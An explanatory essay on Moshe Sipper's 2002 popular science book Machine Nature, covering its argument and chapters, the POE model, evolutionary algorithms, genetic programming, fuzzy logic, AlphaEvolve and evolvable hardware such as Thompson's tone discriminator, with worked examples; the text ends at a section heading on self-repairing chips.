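# Moshe Sipper's "Machine Nature: The Coming Age of Bio-Inspired Computing" (2002)

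## What the book is and what it argues

*Machine Nature: The Coming Age of Bio-Inspired Computing* (2002) is a popular science book by the computer scientist Moshe Sipper. Bio-inspired computing is the design of software or hardware on principles taken from living things, such as evolution, learning and healing. Sipper argues that computers are too rigid, and that engineers can make them more adaptable by studying how organisms cope with change. He wrote for readers with no technical training, and on his own page about the book he advertises its "informal, conversational style".

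McGraw-Hill published *Machine Nature* in New York in the summer of 2002. Ben-Gurion University's record gives the date as July, while the bookseller Schweitzer gives 16 August. Both list 244 pages. The Wellcome Collection's catalogue lists 262, with the bibliography starting on page 243, so 244 is close to the length of the main text. The same catalogue gives the subtitle as "the coming of age of bio-inspired computing", which would be a bolder claim than Sipper's "the coming age".

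### Sipper in 2002

According to the publisher's author note, which the bookseller World of Books reproduces, Sipper was a senior lecturer at Ben-Gurion University in Israel, where he taught computer science. He also had a visiting research post at EPFL, a Swiss federal institute of technology in Lausanne, in its Logic Systems Laboratory. *Scientific American* had described him in almost the same way a year earlier, when it published *Go Forth and Replicate* (Sipper and Reggia, 2001), an article about self-replicating machines for a general audience. The note was probably slightly out of date when the book came out, because *Moshe Sipper, Ph.D., Résumé* (Sipper, 2024) dates his promotion to associate professor to 2001. The résumé also calls the Lausanne post a visiting professorship.

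Sipper was a senior researcher in Lausanne from 1995 to 2001, in a laboratory that was building bio-inspired hardware. Between 1996 and 2002 the Swiss National Science Foundation gave him three grants, worth about 555,000 francs in all, for work on evolving machines made of many small parallel units. In 1999 he won the EPFL Latsis Prize for his research on bio-inspired systems and cellular automata, which are grids of simple cells that each update their state from the states of their neighbours. The book is therefore an insider's account of a field in which he had a stake, and its enthusiasm should be read with that in mind. Sipper is now a professor of artificial intelligence at Ben-Gurion University and lists bio-inspired computing among his earlier interests.

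### The argument of the prologue

Sipper begins by saying that people want faster computers but have also come to expect less rigid ones. Anyone who uses a computer has to be methodical and precise, which goes against human nature. If the user does something the programmers did not provide for, the computer does nothing useful or crashes. Computers are also bad at learning and at dealing with new situations. Sipper attributes all these problems to computers' inability to adapt.

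Sipper uses "adaptation" to mean a system's ability to change itself as circumstances change, so that it keeps working. A program that rewrites its own settings and then fails has not adapted, and neither has one that keeps running only because its circumstances never change. The definition sets no condition on where the change comes from, so a program that only follows a long list of adjustments its programmer wrote in advance would qualify. Judging by his complaint about fixed repertoires, Sipper wants more than this. He wants systems that adjust to circumstances nobody listed beforehand.

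Sipper then says that the best examples of adaptive systems, from bacteria to bumblebees, are products of nature. Computer scientists and engineers have begun to borrow from biology, and he calls the results bio-inspired systems.

This argument uses organisms to show that adaptive systems are possible, and suggests that engineers imitate them. It does not follow that imitation is the best way to build an adaptive machine, and Sipper does not argue the point in the prologue. He had been more careful in *A Phylogenetic, Ontogenetic, and Epigenetic View of Bio-Inspired Hardware Systems* (Sipper, Sanchez and colleagues, 1997), a technical paper he wrote with five Lausanne colleagues. They looked to biology because organisms evolve, adapt and tolerate faults, which engineers had found hard to achieve by traditional methods. They added that an engineer need not copy nature faithfully. For example,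 biologists have given up the Lamarckian idea that offspring inherit what their parents acquired during life, but a programmer can still use it if it works.

A second weakness is that "adaptation" has to cover several different faults. A computer that crashes needs to tolerate errors, one that repeats a mistake needs to learn, and one that cannot interpret a loose remark about the temperature needs a way to handle vague words. Fixing one of these faults would do little for the others, since a machine that learns well can still crash.

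Sipper sums up his programme as a new "ABC" of computing: adaptation, bio-inspiration and complexity. He takes his definition of complexity from Peter Coveney and Roger Highfield's book *Frontiers of Complexity*, where the word refers to the collective behaviour of many interacting basic units, not just to systems being complicated or hard to build. These units can together have emergent properties, which an observer can describe only at the level of the whole. Fireflies, which Sipper and colleagues had used as an illustration in 1997, are an example. Thousands of them may come to flash in unison, although none leads the rest and each adjusts its rhythm only to its neighbours' lights.

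The three letters therefore stand for a goal (adaptation), a source of ideas (biology) and the kind of system that results (complexity). Nobody has written down the behaviour of such a system as a whole, which is attractive if the trouble with computers is that programmers cannot foresee everything. It also makes it harder to know who is in charge, and Sipper devotes a chapter to that question.

Most of this passage predates the 2002 book. The Latsis Foundation (2023) hosts a text from the year of Sipper's prize with nearly the same passage, including the "new wind" sweeping through computing and the string of adjectives for how rigid computers are. For the book, he added the everyday details about crashes and having to be precise.

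### The fifteen chapters

Sipper ends the prologue by introducing each chapter, mostly with a joke or a question. Ten chapters deal with techniques, four with wider questions, and the last concludes the book.

| Chapter | Subject, as Sipper describes it in the prologue |
|---|---|
| 1 | Evolution as a way for engineers to create objects |
| 2 | Evolving computer programs instead of writing them |
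| 3 | Computers that learn, given the right incentive |
| 4 | Adaptive robots |
| 5 | "Fuzzy" reasoning, which copes with phrases like "a bit" and "warm" |
| 6 | "Soft hardware": malleable computer chips |
| 7 | Computers that heal |
| 8 | Immune systems for computers, against viruses |
| 9 | DNA computing |
| 10 | Cellular computers, on the model of a body's cells working together |
| 11 | How natural things differ from human-made ones |
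| 12 | Who controls evolution inside a computer |
| 13 | The "scigineer", a cross between scientist and engineer |
| 14 | Whether human creations could take on a life of their own |
| 15 | From "ABC" to "Z" |

The chapters move roughly from software to hardware and then to stranger materials and architectures. Sipper begins many of the technique chapters with something that annoys computer users and offers a biological ability as the remedy, which connects them to the complaint in the book's opening pages.

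Sipper's word "scigineer", in chapter 13, combines two roles that he and his colleagues described in the 1997 paper. They described the natural scientist as a detective, who analyses and explains what already exists, and the engineer as a builder, who works from a specification and a stock of parts. Someone who evolves a circuit has to be both. She sets up the conditions for evolution, and afterwards may have to investigate the result as if she had found it in nature.

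### The POE model

In the 1997 paper, Sipper and his colleagues had proposed a scheme for relating the ten techniques to one another, the POE model. It places bio-inspired hardware along three axes that correspond to levels of organisation in life: phylogeny, ontogeny and epigenesis. Sipper does not mention the model in the prologue, so this description comes from the paper.

Phylogeny is the evolution of the genetic program over many generations, through copying with occasional mutation and recombination. Chance is essential to it, since without variety a species could not keep up with a changing environment. The artificial counterpart is the evolutionary algorithm, a search method that keeps a population of candidate solutions, selects the better ones and varies them. One example is a circuit board named "firefly", which holds a row of 56 cells. Each cell is either on or off and has its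 own table of rules that sets its next state from the current states of the cells around it. The task is to get the whole row blinking on and off together from any random starting pattern, which is difficult because no cell has information about the row as a whole. The rule tables start out random, and the board evolves them until the row synchronises. The whole process, including the scoring, runs on the board itself, and its only external cable is for power.

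Ontogeny is the development of one individual from its own genetic material. A mother cell divides, every new cell receives a copy of the genome, and the cells then specialise according to where they are. Chance is unwelcome in this process because an error in a single letter of the genome can be lethal. The Lausanne group's example was the "biodule", an artificial cell built as a plastic box with a processor and a memory that holds the complete genome. Each box computes its coordinates in a grid of boxes and then runs the gene for that position. Because every box carries the instructions for all the others, the design is also well suited to self-repair.

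Sipper and his colleagues use "epigenesis" to mean learning through contact with the environment after the individual has formed. (Biologists now mostly use the related word "epigenetics" for something different, chemical changes that affect how genes work.) They treat epigenesis as a separate axis because the genome is too small to specify the brain's wiring item by item, so experience has to supply much of the detail. *An Introduction To Bio-Inspired Machines*, a later book chapter by Sipper, Sanchez and colleagues, puts the human brain at about 10¹⁰ neurons and 10¹⁴ connections, and the genome at about 3 × 10⁹ letters. Each letter is one of four, so it carries two bits. The whole genome therefore holds 6 × 10⁹ bits, or one bit for about every 17,000 connections.

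Their hardware example for this axis was FAST, a neural network, which is a system of simple connected units that learns by adjusting itself to its inputs. FAST sorts inputs into groups that are not defined in advance. Each unit, or neuron, stores a reference pattern and a threshold, which together determine the inputs it responds to most. Both change during learning. When an input differs enough from earlier ones, the network adds a neuron, and a random process switches some existing neurons off. The working prototype had four neurons.

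The model is useful because it separates two kinds of adaptation, change over generations and change within one lifetime. Ontogeny fits the book's theme less well. The paper defines it as development essentially without influence from the environment, and a process that the environment doesn't influence can hardly adapt to it, except in the limited sense of restoring a damaged system. Evolved programs, healing and learning have obvious places on the model's axes, and the paper classes immune systems as epigenetic, but the book's chapters on fuzzy reasoning and DNA computing are hard to place.

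Sipper and colleagues did not expect the scheme to last, and hoped it would not. Nearly all the hardware of 1997 fell on only one of its three axes. They wanted machines that combined all three, such as a neural network running on self-replicating cells whose genome evolves, and they wrote that the field would have succeeded when the scheme was no longer useful.

### What Sipper forecasts, and how firmly

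The prologue contains little that anyone could check, despite the book's subtitle about a "coming age". Sipper writes that the influence of biology on computing is "slowly but surely inching its way toward the mainstream". He is confident about the direction but gives no date and does not define the mainstream. He adds that some ideas had already reached products such as cars and washing machines, and that both industry and universities were studying most of the book's topics.

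Sipper mentions only one time span. He writes that seeds researchers sow now may grow into "marvelous trees of knowledge 20 or 30 years hence", which would be between 2022 and 2032. The sentence is part of his defence of research without immediate uses, which he illustrates with the story of William Gladstone asking Michael Faraday what electricity was good for and hearing that he might one day tax it. Sipper says only that the seeds may grow, and he names no technique that will have matured by then and no result that would prove him wrong. The passage is better read as a bet that the field as a whole would produce valuable results within a generation than as a prediction about a particular technology, such as self-repairing chips.

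The publisher's copy is bolder than the book. According to the description at World of Books, computer scientists "have crossed the line between machines and living organisms", and the reader will meet machines that are "perhaps - one day - living". In the prologue, Sipper says only that the gap between silicon circuits and carbon beings "is starting to close", and he leaves machine life as an open question for chapter 14. He apparently had no strong objection to the phrase about crossing the line, since he repeats it on his own website.

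His most extravagant statement about the future comes at the end of the technical paper, where he and his colleagues, "looking (and dreaming)" ahead, imagined molecular-scale machines that evolve, reproduce, regenerate and learn, and that form new species alongside carbon-based ones. They gave no date for this either, and they acknowledged how far off it was. Judged by genome size, one of the most complex artificial systems they could find was a self-replicating machine that the mathematician John von Neumann had designed on paper in the 1940s. Its genome was almost a hundred times smaller than that of a simple bacterium, and flipping a single bit would almost always destroy the machine.

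## Software and robots that evolve and learn

Sipper's first five chapters cover evolution, evolved programs, learning, adaptive robots and fuzzy reasoning. Computers now do much of what he hoped for in those chapters, mainly because of language models (very large neural networks trained on text) and less because of evolution.

### Evolution as a search method

Chapter 1 is about engineers who use evolution as "an entirely new way of creating objects". They use evolutionary algorithms. A person decides how to represent a candidate solution, often as a string of symbols, and supplies a fitness function, the rule that scores each candidate. The computer generates a population of random candidates and scores them. It then picks parents, favouring those with high scores, and swaps parts between pairs of them to produce children (crossover), with a few random changes (mutation). The children replace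 their parents, and the computer repeats the process from the scoring step until a candidate is good enough.

A toy problem is enough to follow one turn of the loop by hand. Each candidate is a string of six bits, and its score is the number of 1s. The best string is obviously 111111, but the algorithm has only the scores to go on. The population has four strings:

| String | Score | Chance of selection at each draw |
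|---|---|---|
| 110100 | 3 | 30% |
| 010111 | 4 | 40% |
| 001000 | 1 | 10% |
| 100010 | 2 | 20% |

The computer picks each parent at random, with a string's chance of being picked proportional to its score. Suppose the four picks are 010111, 110100, 010111 again and 100010, so 001000 leaves no offspring. The computer then cuts each pair of parents at a random point and swaps their tails. Finally, it flips one randomly chosen bit among the 24 in the four new strings.

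| Parents | Cut | Children | After mutation | New score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 010111 and 110100 | after bit 3 | 010100 | 010100 | 2 |
| | | 110111 | 110111 | 5 |
| 010111 and 100010 | after bit 2 | 010010 | 011010 | 3 |
| | | 100111 | 100111 | 4 |

The average score has risen from 2.5 to 3.5, and the best from 4 to 5. Selection accounts for most of the rise in the average, since the chosen parents already averaged 3.25. Crossover only moves 1s between strings, so it didn't change the average, but it produced one string better than either of its parents. The lucky mutation added only one point, but it restored a 1 in third place, which had been lost when the only string that had one died out. No amount of crossover could have produced 111111 without that 1, and now two more well-placed crossovers would be enough.

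In *An Introduction to Artificial Life*, an article from his Lausanne years, Sipper recommended evolution partly as a cure for this rigidity, since an evolving program can adapt to events its programmer did not foresee. But once an evolved program is installed and stops evolving, it is as rigid as any other. To keep evolving, it needs a fitness score that still measures the right thing when conditions change, and an owner who can tolerate the failures in every new generation.

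Toffoli (1999) was less hopeful. In *What you always wanted to know about genetic algorithms*, he asked why such algorithms had found only a modest place in engineering after thirty years. He answered that engineers have to meet a specification, while natural evolution never has to deliver a particular product. The cheetah is fast, but its ancestors did not have to become fast and might have done as well by becoming stealthy.

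Toffoli's example is a fitness function for evolving a camera. If the function checks only whether the finished object takes photographs, nearly every candidate scores zero and selection has no differences to act on. It therefore has to reward intermediate steps, such as a lens or a light-tight box, in a sensible order, without rewarding things that merely look like cameras. Writing such a function takes most of the knowledge needed to design a camera, which defeats the purpose of evolving one. He thought evolution worked fastest in arms races, where the standard rises with the population. Once some trees grow taller, for example, the rest need to be taller still to reach the light.

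Toffoli acknowledged that this is an argument from principle. It is weakest where partial success is easy to score, which is roughly where evolutionary algorithms have done well. In *AlphaEvolve*, Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) cite scheduling and finding formulas that fit data among the algorithms' successes. They point to a second difficulty, that people have had to design the rules for mutation and crossover by hand.

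### Evolving computer programs

Chapter 2 describes genetic programming, in which an evolutionary algorithm evolves computer programs instead of a programmer writing them. Sipper credits the technique to John Koza, who built on John Holland's earlier work on genetic algorithms.

The usual way to make programs suitable for crossover is to write them as trees. In the tree for x × x + 1, the plus sign is the trunk, with x × x on one branch and 1 on the other. Suppose the task is to find a formula that gives 3, 8 and 15 when x is 1, 2 and 3. The parent x × x + 1 gives 2, 5 and 10, a total error of 9. A second parent, 5 − (x + x), gives 3, 1 and −1, a total error of 23. If crossover swaps the branch 1 in the first with the branch (x + x) in the second, the children are x × x + (x + x) and 5 − 1. The first child gives exactly 3, 8 and 15, while the second always gives 4 and will probably die out.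 The swap always produces a valid formula because every branch yields a number, so any branch can replace another.

Swapping random stretches of code between two programs in an ordinary language such as Java seldom produces a program that compiles, so most genetic programming used small special-purpose languages. Orlov and Sipper (2011), in *Flight of the FINCH through the Java Wilderness*, tried to evolve ordinary Java programs instead. Their system, FINCH, works on bytecode, the simpler instructions into which a compiler translates Java. Before it swaps two stretches of bytecode, it checks that the new stretch takes in and leaves behind the same kinds of values as the old one, and that every variable it reads already has a value. If the check fails, FINCH picks other stretches. It also counts each program's steps and stops any program that runs too long, since evolved programs easily fall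 into endless loops.

In their most telling test, Orlov and Sipper used FINCH to repair faulty tic-tac-toe programs. They wrote a perfect player and then made four faulty versions, each with one mistake that a good programmer might make. One mistake, swapping two variables in a comparison, made the program lose 87% of its games against the perfect player, as many as a player that moved at random. FINCH started from 2,048 copies of a faulty program and ran for up to 16 generations. Programs scored by beating each other in a knockout tournament, so they faced stronger opponents as the population improved, as in Toffoli's arms races. For all four faults, FINCH evolved players that never lost to the perfect one.

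In one repair, FINCH produced the comparison "−beta ≥ −alpha", which is equivalent to the correct "alpha ≥ beta" but in a form that few people would write. Crossover had copied the two negated terms from another line of the same program. FINCH could make this repair because the parts it needed were already in the program, which was also short and one edit away from correct. Orlov and Sipper acknowledged that FINCH still needs a suitable fitness function and that in some cases a person might do better by hand.

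Researchers still work on genetic programming without language models. *Galop* (2026), for example, presents a system that runs genetic programming at billion scale on a single graphics processor.

### Learning from errors

In chapter 3, Sipper answers the complaint "Why doesn't a computer ever learn?" by saying that it can, "given the right incentive". The most important method has been the neural network, in which the incentive is usually a measure of error.

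A single unit is enough to show the principle. It multiplies each input by a weight, the strength of that connection, and adds up the results. (Most units then pass the sum through a curve, which this example leaves out.) Suppose the inputs are 2 and 1 and the weights are 0.5 and 0.3. The output is 0.5 × 2 + 0.3 × 1 = 1.3. If the right answer was 2, the error is 0.7. The learning rule adds to each weight the error times that weight's input, scaled down by a learning rate, here 0.1:

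- First weight: 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.7 × 2 = 0.64
- Second weight: 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.7 × 1 = 0.37

With the same inputs, the unit now gives 0.64 × 2 + 0.37 × 1 = 1.65, and the error has halved to 0.35. The first weight changed more because its larger input contributed more to the result. Training repeats this over many examples, adjusting the weights in small steps so that one example does not undo what the unit learned from the others. In a network with many layers, a procedure called backpropagation works backwards from the output error to calculate how much each weight contributed to it.

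An evolutionary algorithm could also find good weights, by trying random changes and keeping the ones that score better. The learning rule instead calculates which way to move every weight at once. This advantage is negligible with two weights but enormous with billions, which helps explain why learning overtook evolution as the main route to artificial intelligence. Novikov and colleagues note that one network design, the transformer, underlies most modern neural networks, from language models to AlphaFold, which predicts the structure of proteins.

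Learning of this kind does not guarantee adaptation in Sipper's sense. If the engineers keep the weights fixed after training, the network responds to new circumstances using only what it has already learned.

Sipper's research has changed with the field. ML Anthology, an index of machine learning papers, lists one by him on neural networks from 1992 and four from 2023 to 2025. The recent papers are mostly about how networks fail under attack. They include a 2024 paper on "jailbreaking" language models (getting them to ignore their safety rules) and a 2025 paper with Tal Alter and Raz Lapid on the robustness of Kolmogorov-Arnold networks, a newer type of neural network.

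### Adaptive robots

Sipper introduces chapter 4 by asking why R2D2 and C3PO exist only on the screen. He describes no real robots in the prologue, but in his article on artificial life he explained the approach of the roboticist Rodney Brooks. Brooks built robots to work among people, for instance by going round a building and collecting rubbish. Their control systems had layers, the lowest of which avoided obstacles. The next layer made the robot wander about, and could ignore obstacles because the first handled them. Higher layers could override lower ones, which otherwise kept working, and no central controller held a plan of the whole.

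Brooks based this on the history of life. Moving, sensing and surviving took most of evolutionary time to develop, while language and reasoning appeared only very recently. He inferred that reasoning must be fairly simple once the basic abilities are in place. Engineers have since worked in the opposite order, first building language models that reason and write without a body and now adding them to robots. The inference was doubtful anyway, because how long an ability took to evolve is weak evidence of how hard it is to engineer.

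Brooks's layers also do not learn. Sipper called the addition of new layers "a sort of robotic evolution", but an engineer added them. Two lines of current work come closer to the chapter's title. One gives robots large trained networks. Google DeepMind lists a model called Gemini Robotics, for machines that "perceive, reason, use tools and interact", though a product listing is not evidence of how well such robots work in an unfamiliar kitchen. The other combines the techniques of Sipper's earlier chapters. *Automatic Robot Task Planning by Integrating Large Language Model with Genetic Programming* (2025) describes the evolution of behaviour trees, which are branching plans that specify what a robot should do under which conditions. Like formulas, these plans suit genetic programming because crossover can move whole branches from one to another.

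### "It's a bit warm in here"

Chapter 5 is about computers that can cope with vague words such as "warm", which are difficult for a conventional program. If the programmer sets the limit for "warm" at 22 °C, the program treats a room at 21.9 °C as not warm at all and a room at 22.1 °C as completely warm, which is not how people use the word.

Fuzzy logic replaces a sharp limit with a degree of membership between 0 and 1. An engineer might decide that a room is warm to degree 0 at 18 °C or below and to degree 1 at 26 °C or above, with the degree rising in a straight line in between. A room at 23 °C is then warm to degree (23 − 18) / (26 − 18) = 0.625. This degree measures how well the word "warm" fits the room. It is not a probability, because the temperature is known.

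A controller's rules can then use the word. Suppose the same room is "comfortable" to the remaining degree, 0.375, and a fan has two rules: run at 200 revolutions per minute if the room is comfortable, and at 1,000 if it is warm. Both rules apply in part, so the controller takes a weighted average, 0.375 × 200 + 0.625 × 1,000 = 700. The fan speeds up smoothly as the room heats up, and a technician can read the rules and see why. Fuzzy logic is still common in machine control for these reasons.

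Fuzzy logic has not become the way computers understand speech. Someone who says "It's a bit warm in here" may want a window open, or may be worried about the heating bill but too polite to mention it. A degree of warmth such as 0.625 doesn't capture either meaning. An engineer also has to choose every word, curve and rule in advance, so a fuzzy controller can handle vague words but not the unforeseen situations that Sipper complained about in the prologue. Language models can usually interpret the whole remark, having learned from examples of how people talk, without anyone defining "warm".

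### The fifty-year forecast

In 2010, eight years after the book, Orlov and Sipper forecast that in about fifty years people would be able to program computers by means of evolution, and that this would be "not merely possible but indeed prevalent" (quoted in *Darwinian Software Engineering*, a page on Sipper's website). That would be about 2060, well beyond the 20 or 30 years Sipper mentioned in the book. In a competition entry, Orlov and Sipper described their system, FINCH, as a step on the "(long) path" to that goal. Sipper (2012) argued for evolving programs again in *Darwinian software engineering*, presenting it as an entirely new paradigm for producing software.

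The best evidence for the forecast so far comes from systems that combine evolution with language models. The best known is AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025. The user supplies a working but possibly crude program, marks the parts AlphaEvolve may change, and writes a function that scores the result. AlphaEvolve builds a prompt from a parent program in its database and some other good programs as examples. A language model then proposes a change to the parent's code, and AlphaEvolve runs and scores the changed program and adds it to the database.

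This is recognisably the loop of chapter 1. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), a follow-up on AlphaEvolve's use in mathematics, describes the language model as the source of mutations and the user's scoring code as the fitness function. The mutations have changed the most. Orlov and Sipper needed elaborate checks to stop random swaps from breaking Java programs. A language model has been trained on a great deal of human code, so its changes are far from random and often make sense.

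Novikov and colleagues report that AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The previous best general method, which follows from Volker Strassen's 1969 work, needs 49. AlphaEvolve evolved a program that searches for multiplication procedures, rather than evolving a procedure directly. That program used gradient-based learning, the family of methods that includes the weight update above. On more than 50 other mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve matched the best known construction in about 75% of cases and improved on it in about 20%.

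Google also applied the system to its own computers. An evolved scheduling rule recovers on average 0.7% of the company's computing resources, which would otherwise sit idle. Another evolved rule sped up an important piece of the code that trains Gemini, Google's language model, by 23% on average and cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. Google began selling access to AlphaEvolve through a private preview in December 2025, and Vuskovic and Nawalgaria (2025) added in an update that it became generally available in July 2026.

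Novikov and colleagues tested whether evolution adds anything to the language model by giving the model the same initial program every time, so that it could not build on earlier improvements. Performance dropped markedly on both problems they tried. Other groups have since built similar systems. *CodeEvolve* (2025) presents an open-source one that equals or beats AlphaEvolve's published results on 5 of 9 benchmarks. Singh's *CodeEvolve* (2026), a different system with the same name, is closer to what Orlov and Sipper had in mind because it improves existing Java programs. Singh ran it on a large company's code, and it made seven slow functions about 15 times faster on average. It beat a single attempt by a language model on five of the seven but had no advantage on the other two.

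Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, examined 121 runs of four such systems, and their findings are less impressive than the headline results. The systems most often just adjusted a number in the code, although structural changes were more likely to help. About 30% of the lines the models added were exact copies of lines the search had deleted earlier. Each run had 100 rounds, yet the winning program was typically only four to six generations from the starting one, and most of the remaining effort went into dead ends. Some gains were illusory. On one programming contest problem, a system improved its score on the public tests while its rating on the hidden ones fell by 1,610 points.

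The fitness function is still the bottleneck, as Toffoli would have predicted. AlphaEvolve needs problems that a computer can score automatically, and Novikov and colleagues acknowledge that this rules out work that depends on manual experiments. Even in mathematics, *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts spent many months discovering the hidden constraints and the scoring that would steer AlphaEvolve towards valid solutions.

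Sixteen years into the fifty-year forecast, programming by evolution is possible for problems with a reliable automatic score, but it is not prevalent. Programming by language model has become prevalent instead, and a language model usually writes the code directly, without a population or a fitness function. Orlov and Sipper were right that programmers would hand over much of their work to machines, and it happened decades before their date. To become the usual method by 2060, evolution would have to offer something that a single good attempt by a language model does not, on ordinary software as well as on the problems with reliable scores where it now succeeds.

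## Hardware that evolves, repairs itself or computes with cells and molecules

Chapters 6 to 10 cover the machines that run programs, after the earlier chapters on programs themselves. Engineers use evolution to design small circuits, and many large chips contain spare parts, but computer immune systems, DNA computers and cellular computers have mostly stayed in the laboratory. None of these five techniques has changed how manufacturers build ordinary computers.

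### A chip's settings as a genome

Chapter 6 is about "soft hardware", chips whose circuits people can change after manufacture. The most important kind is the field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a grid of small logic cells with wires between them. A string of bits, the configuration, sets what each cell computes, which cells connect, and where signals enter and leave. In the 1999 article *Quo Vadis Evolvable Hardware?*, Sipper and his colleagues contrast the FPGA with an ordinary processor, which fetches, decodes and executes one instruction after another. An FPGA reads its configuration once and then operates as the circuit the bits describe.

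An evolutionary algorithm mutates and recombines candidates, which is easy to do with strings of bits. Many FPGAs define a cell by listing its output for every combination of inputs. For a cell with two inputs, the combinations are 00, 01, 10 and 11, and the list 0001 makes it an AND gate, which outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1. If a mutation flips the second bit, the list becomes 0101 and the cell copies its second input. If another mutation then flips the third bit, the list becomes 0111, an OR gate. Other bits control the wiring, so a mutation can also reroute a signal. To score a candidate, the computer loads it onto the chip and measures how well the circuit works.

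Sipper and colleagues wrote that this had been impractical until the mid-1990s because configurations were tens of thousands of bits long and many random strings described invalid circuits, such as ones with short circuits. Xilinx's 6200 family of FPGAs eased both problems because any string was safe to load and engineers could configure each cell separately.

### Thompson's tone discriminator

Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex was the first to evolve an FPGA's configuration directly on the chip, as he describes in *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics* (1996). He wanted a circuit that would distinguish a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone by outputting a steady 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. This is easy with a clock to time the input, but he allowed no clock and no components outside the chip. The circuit could use only a 10-by-10 corner of the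 chip's cells, each of which reacts in less than 5 nanoseconds. One cycle of the slower tone lasts a millisecond, more than 200,000 times as long. Many people told Thompson that such a circuit could not work.

Each candidate was a string of 1,800 bits, 18 for each cell. Thompson started with 50 random strings. The best string of each generation survived unchanged, and offspring with an average of 2.7 mutations each filled the other 49 places. To score a circuit, his equipment played it ten half-second tones in random order, five of each frequency, and measured how much its average output voltage differed between the two frequencies. An earlier scoring method had failed; it checked only whether the output counted as a logical 1 or 0. The circuit, like Toffoli's camera, could evolve only if partial success brought some benefit.

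The best of the first 50 circuits put out 5 volts whatever its input. After 220 generations, the best one more or less copied its input to its output. By generation 3,500 the output looked perfect on an oscilloscope, and the last stray spikes disappeared around generation 4,100. Thompson stopped at generation 5,000. The whole run took two to three weeks, including about two weeks for the 250,000 tests at five seconds each.

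The finished circuit was very hard to understand. It had no separate modules, and signals looped back through it in many places. A logic gate is a small group of transistors, which designers normally keep fully on or fully off. The evolved circuit relied on what the transistors did between those two states instead of using the gates as logic.

Thompson first removed every cell with no path to the output, which left about half of them. He then looked for cells he could freeze at a constant value without affecting the behaviour. Only 32 cells mattered. Some of these had no connected path to the output, yet freezing one of them badly damaged the circuit. Thompson suspected that such cells influenced their neighbours through the power supply or electromagnetic coupling, but he did not establish which.

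A circuit that depends on such effects may fail under other conditions. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) says that Thompson's circuit worked only at the temperature of the laboratory, but Thompson found that it worked over the whole 10 °C range in which the population had evolved, and made small errors outside it. The best circuit lost about 7% of its fitness when he moved it to another part of the same chip, but another member of the population was almost perfect there, and 100 more generations restored perfect performance. He proposed testing every candidate on about ten chips at different temperatures and voltages, so that only robust circuits would score well.

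Thompson's explanation for why the circuit uses so few components also explains why it is hard to understand. Human designers divide a circuit into parts and limit how the parts can interact so that they can work out what it will do. These restrictions waste some of what the silicon can do, but they let engineers understand a circuit and expect it to work on another chip.

### The scalability wall

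Sipper and his colleagues had large hopes for such chips in *Quo Vadis Evolvable Hardware?*. They expected processors with a reconfigurable part to reach "every desktop", and thought that manufacturers might ship computers only partly designed and let them evolve in use. They also named several obstacles:

- Configuring a chip was at least as hard as programming a processor, and the tools were much worse.
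- Evolution could spare people the design work, but natural evolution had needed enormous amounts of time and material, and most of its lines had died out.
- Nature's levels of organisation, from molecules to cells to organisms, had themselves evolved, while engineers had to build such levels into their machines by hand.

They thought the best course might be for people to make the initial design and for the machine to adapt it afterwards.

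Gianluca Tempesti, who had worked on the Lausanne hardware, put it more bluntly eight years later. Tempesti (2007) wrote in *Biological Inspiration in the Design of Computing Systems* that evolutionary approaches had hit a "scalability wall" and had to get round it before they could go beyond "toy" applications. Each extra configuration bit doubles the number of possible circuits, so Thompson's 1,800 bits allow about 10⁵⁴² of them. Testing also gets harder as circuits grow. A circuit that multiplies two 8-bit numbers has 65,536 possible inputs, which a computer can check in an instant, but one that multiplies two 32-bit numbers has about 1.8 × 10¹⁹.

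According to *Evolving Hardware by Direct Bitstream Manipulation of a Modern FPGA* (2022), researchers had largely abandoned Thompson's method because the makers of later FPGAs did not document their configuration formats. Open-source tools have since made some of the formats usable, and the paper reports a new tone discriminator evolved on a modern chip. The equipment can try configurations over 130 times faster than earlier attempts of this kind, but the task is the same one used in 1996.

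Evolution has done better at designing small arithmetic circuits in software. Neural networks perform billions of multiplications and tolerate small errors, so a slightly inaccurate multiplier can be worth using if it saves space and power. *Genetic Programming with Transformer-Based Mutation for Approximate Circuit Design* (2026) describes the established method, which starts from an exact circuit and mutates it to find smaller versions whose worst error stays below a limit. *Multi-Objective Coevolution of Prompts and Templates for Circuit Approximation* (2026) notes that building EvoApproxLib, an existing library of such circuits, took many computationally demanding runs and that its circuits are hard to improve further.

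Qi, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *CircuitsDNA*, evolved 8-bit multipliers with four settings, so that a chip can trade accuracy for power while it runs. A solver tries to prove that each promising candidate stays within its error limits. If the solver runs out of time, other processors check every possible input while the search continues. In simulations, one multiplier took up 27% less area than an exact one, and the product of its area and power was 56% lower when it ran a small image-recognition network. The 56% saving came from a setting that allows errors of up to 12% of the largest possible output. Networks lost less than 2% of their accuracy at error limits of 1% or less, but one lost almost four percentage points at a limit of 2.5%.

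This approach avoids the obstacle because the circuits are small, the search starts from a working circuit, and a multiplier has an exact definition to check against. It is also much less than Sipper and his colleagues wanted. In 1997 they suggested calling such work "evolutionary circuit design" and argued that only machines evolving in an open-ended environment, with no goal set from outside, would deserve the name "evolvable hardware".

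Evolution guided by language models is now used in chip design too. *VPR-Evolve* (2026) uses it to rewrite and improve the software that arranges circuits on an FPGA, and tests the results on circuits of 37,000 to 167,000 elements. People still design the circuits themselves. By Google DeepMind's own account (2026), the silicon of its next AI processors includes a circuit proposed by AlphaEvolve.

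Hardware that adapts during use is rarer. *Real Time Evolvable Hardware for Optimal Reconfiguration of Cusp-Like Pulse Shapers* (2024) presents a signal filter on an FPGA that evolves new settings as its sensor's electronics age. People designed the filter and evolution only retunes it, which is the compromise Sipper and his colleagues recommended. The filter is a prototype, tested on one case of real degradation and on synthetic data. As of 2026, evolving circuits at the design stage is an established research method with some industrial use, but chips that keep evolving during use are still experimental.

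### Chips that repair themselves

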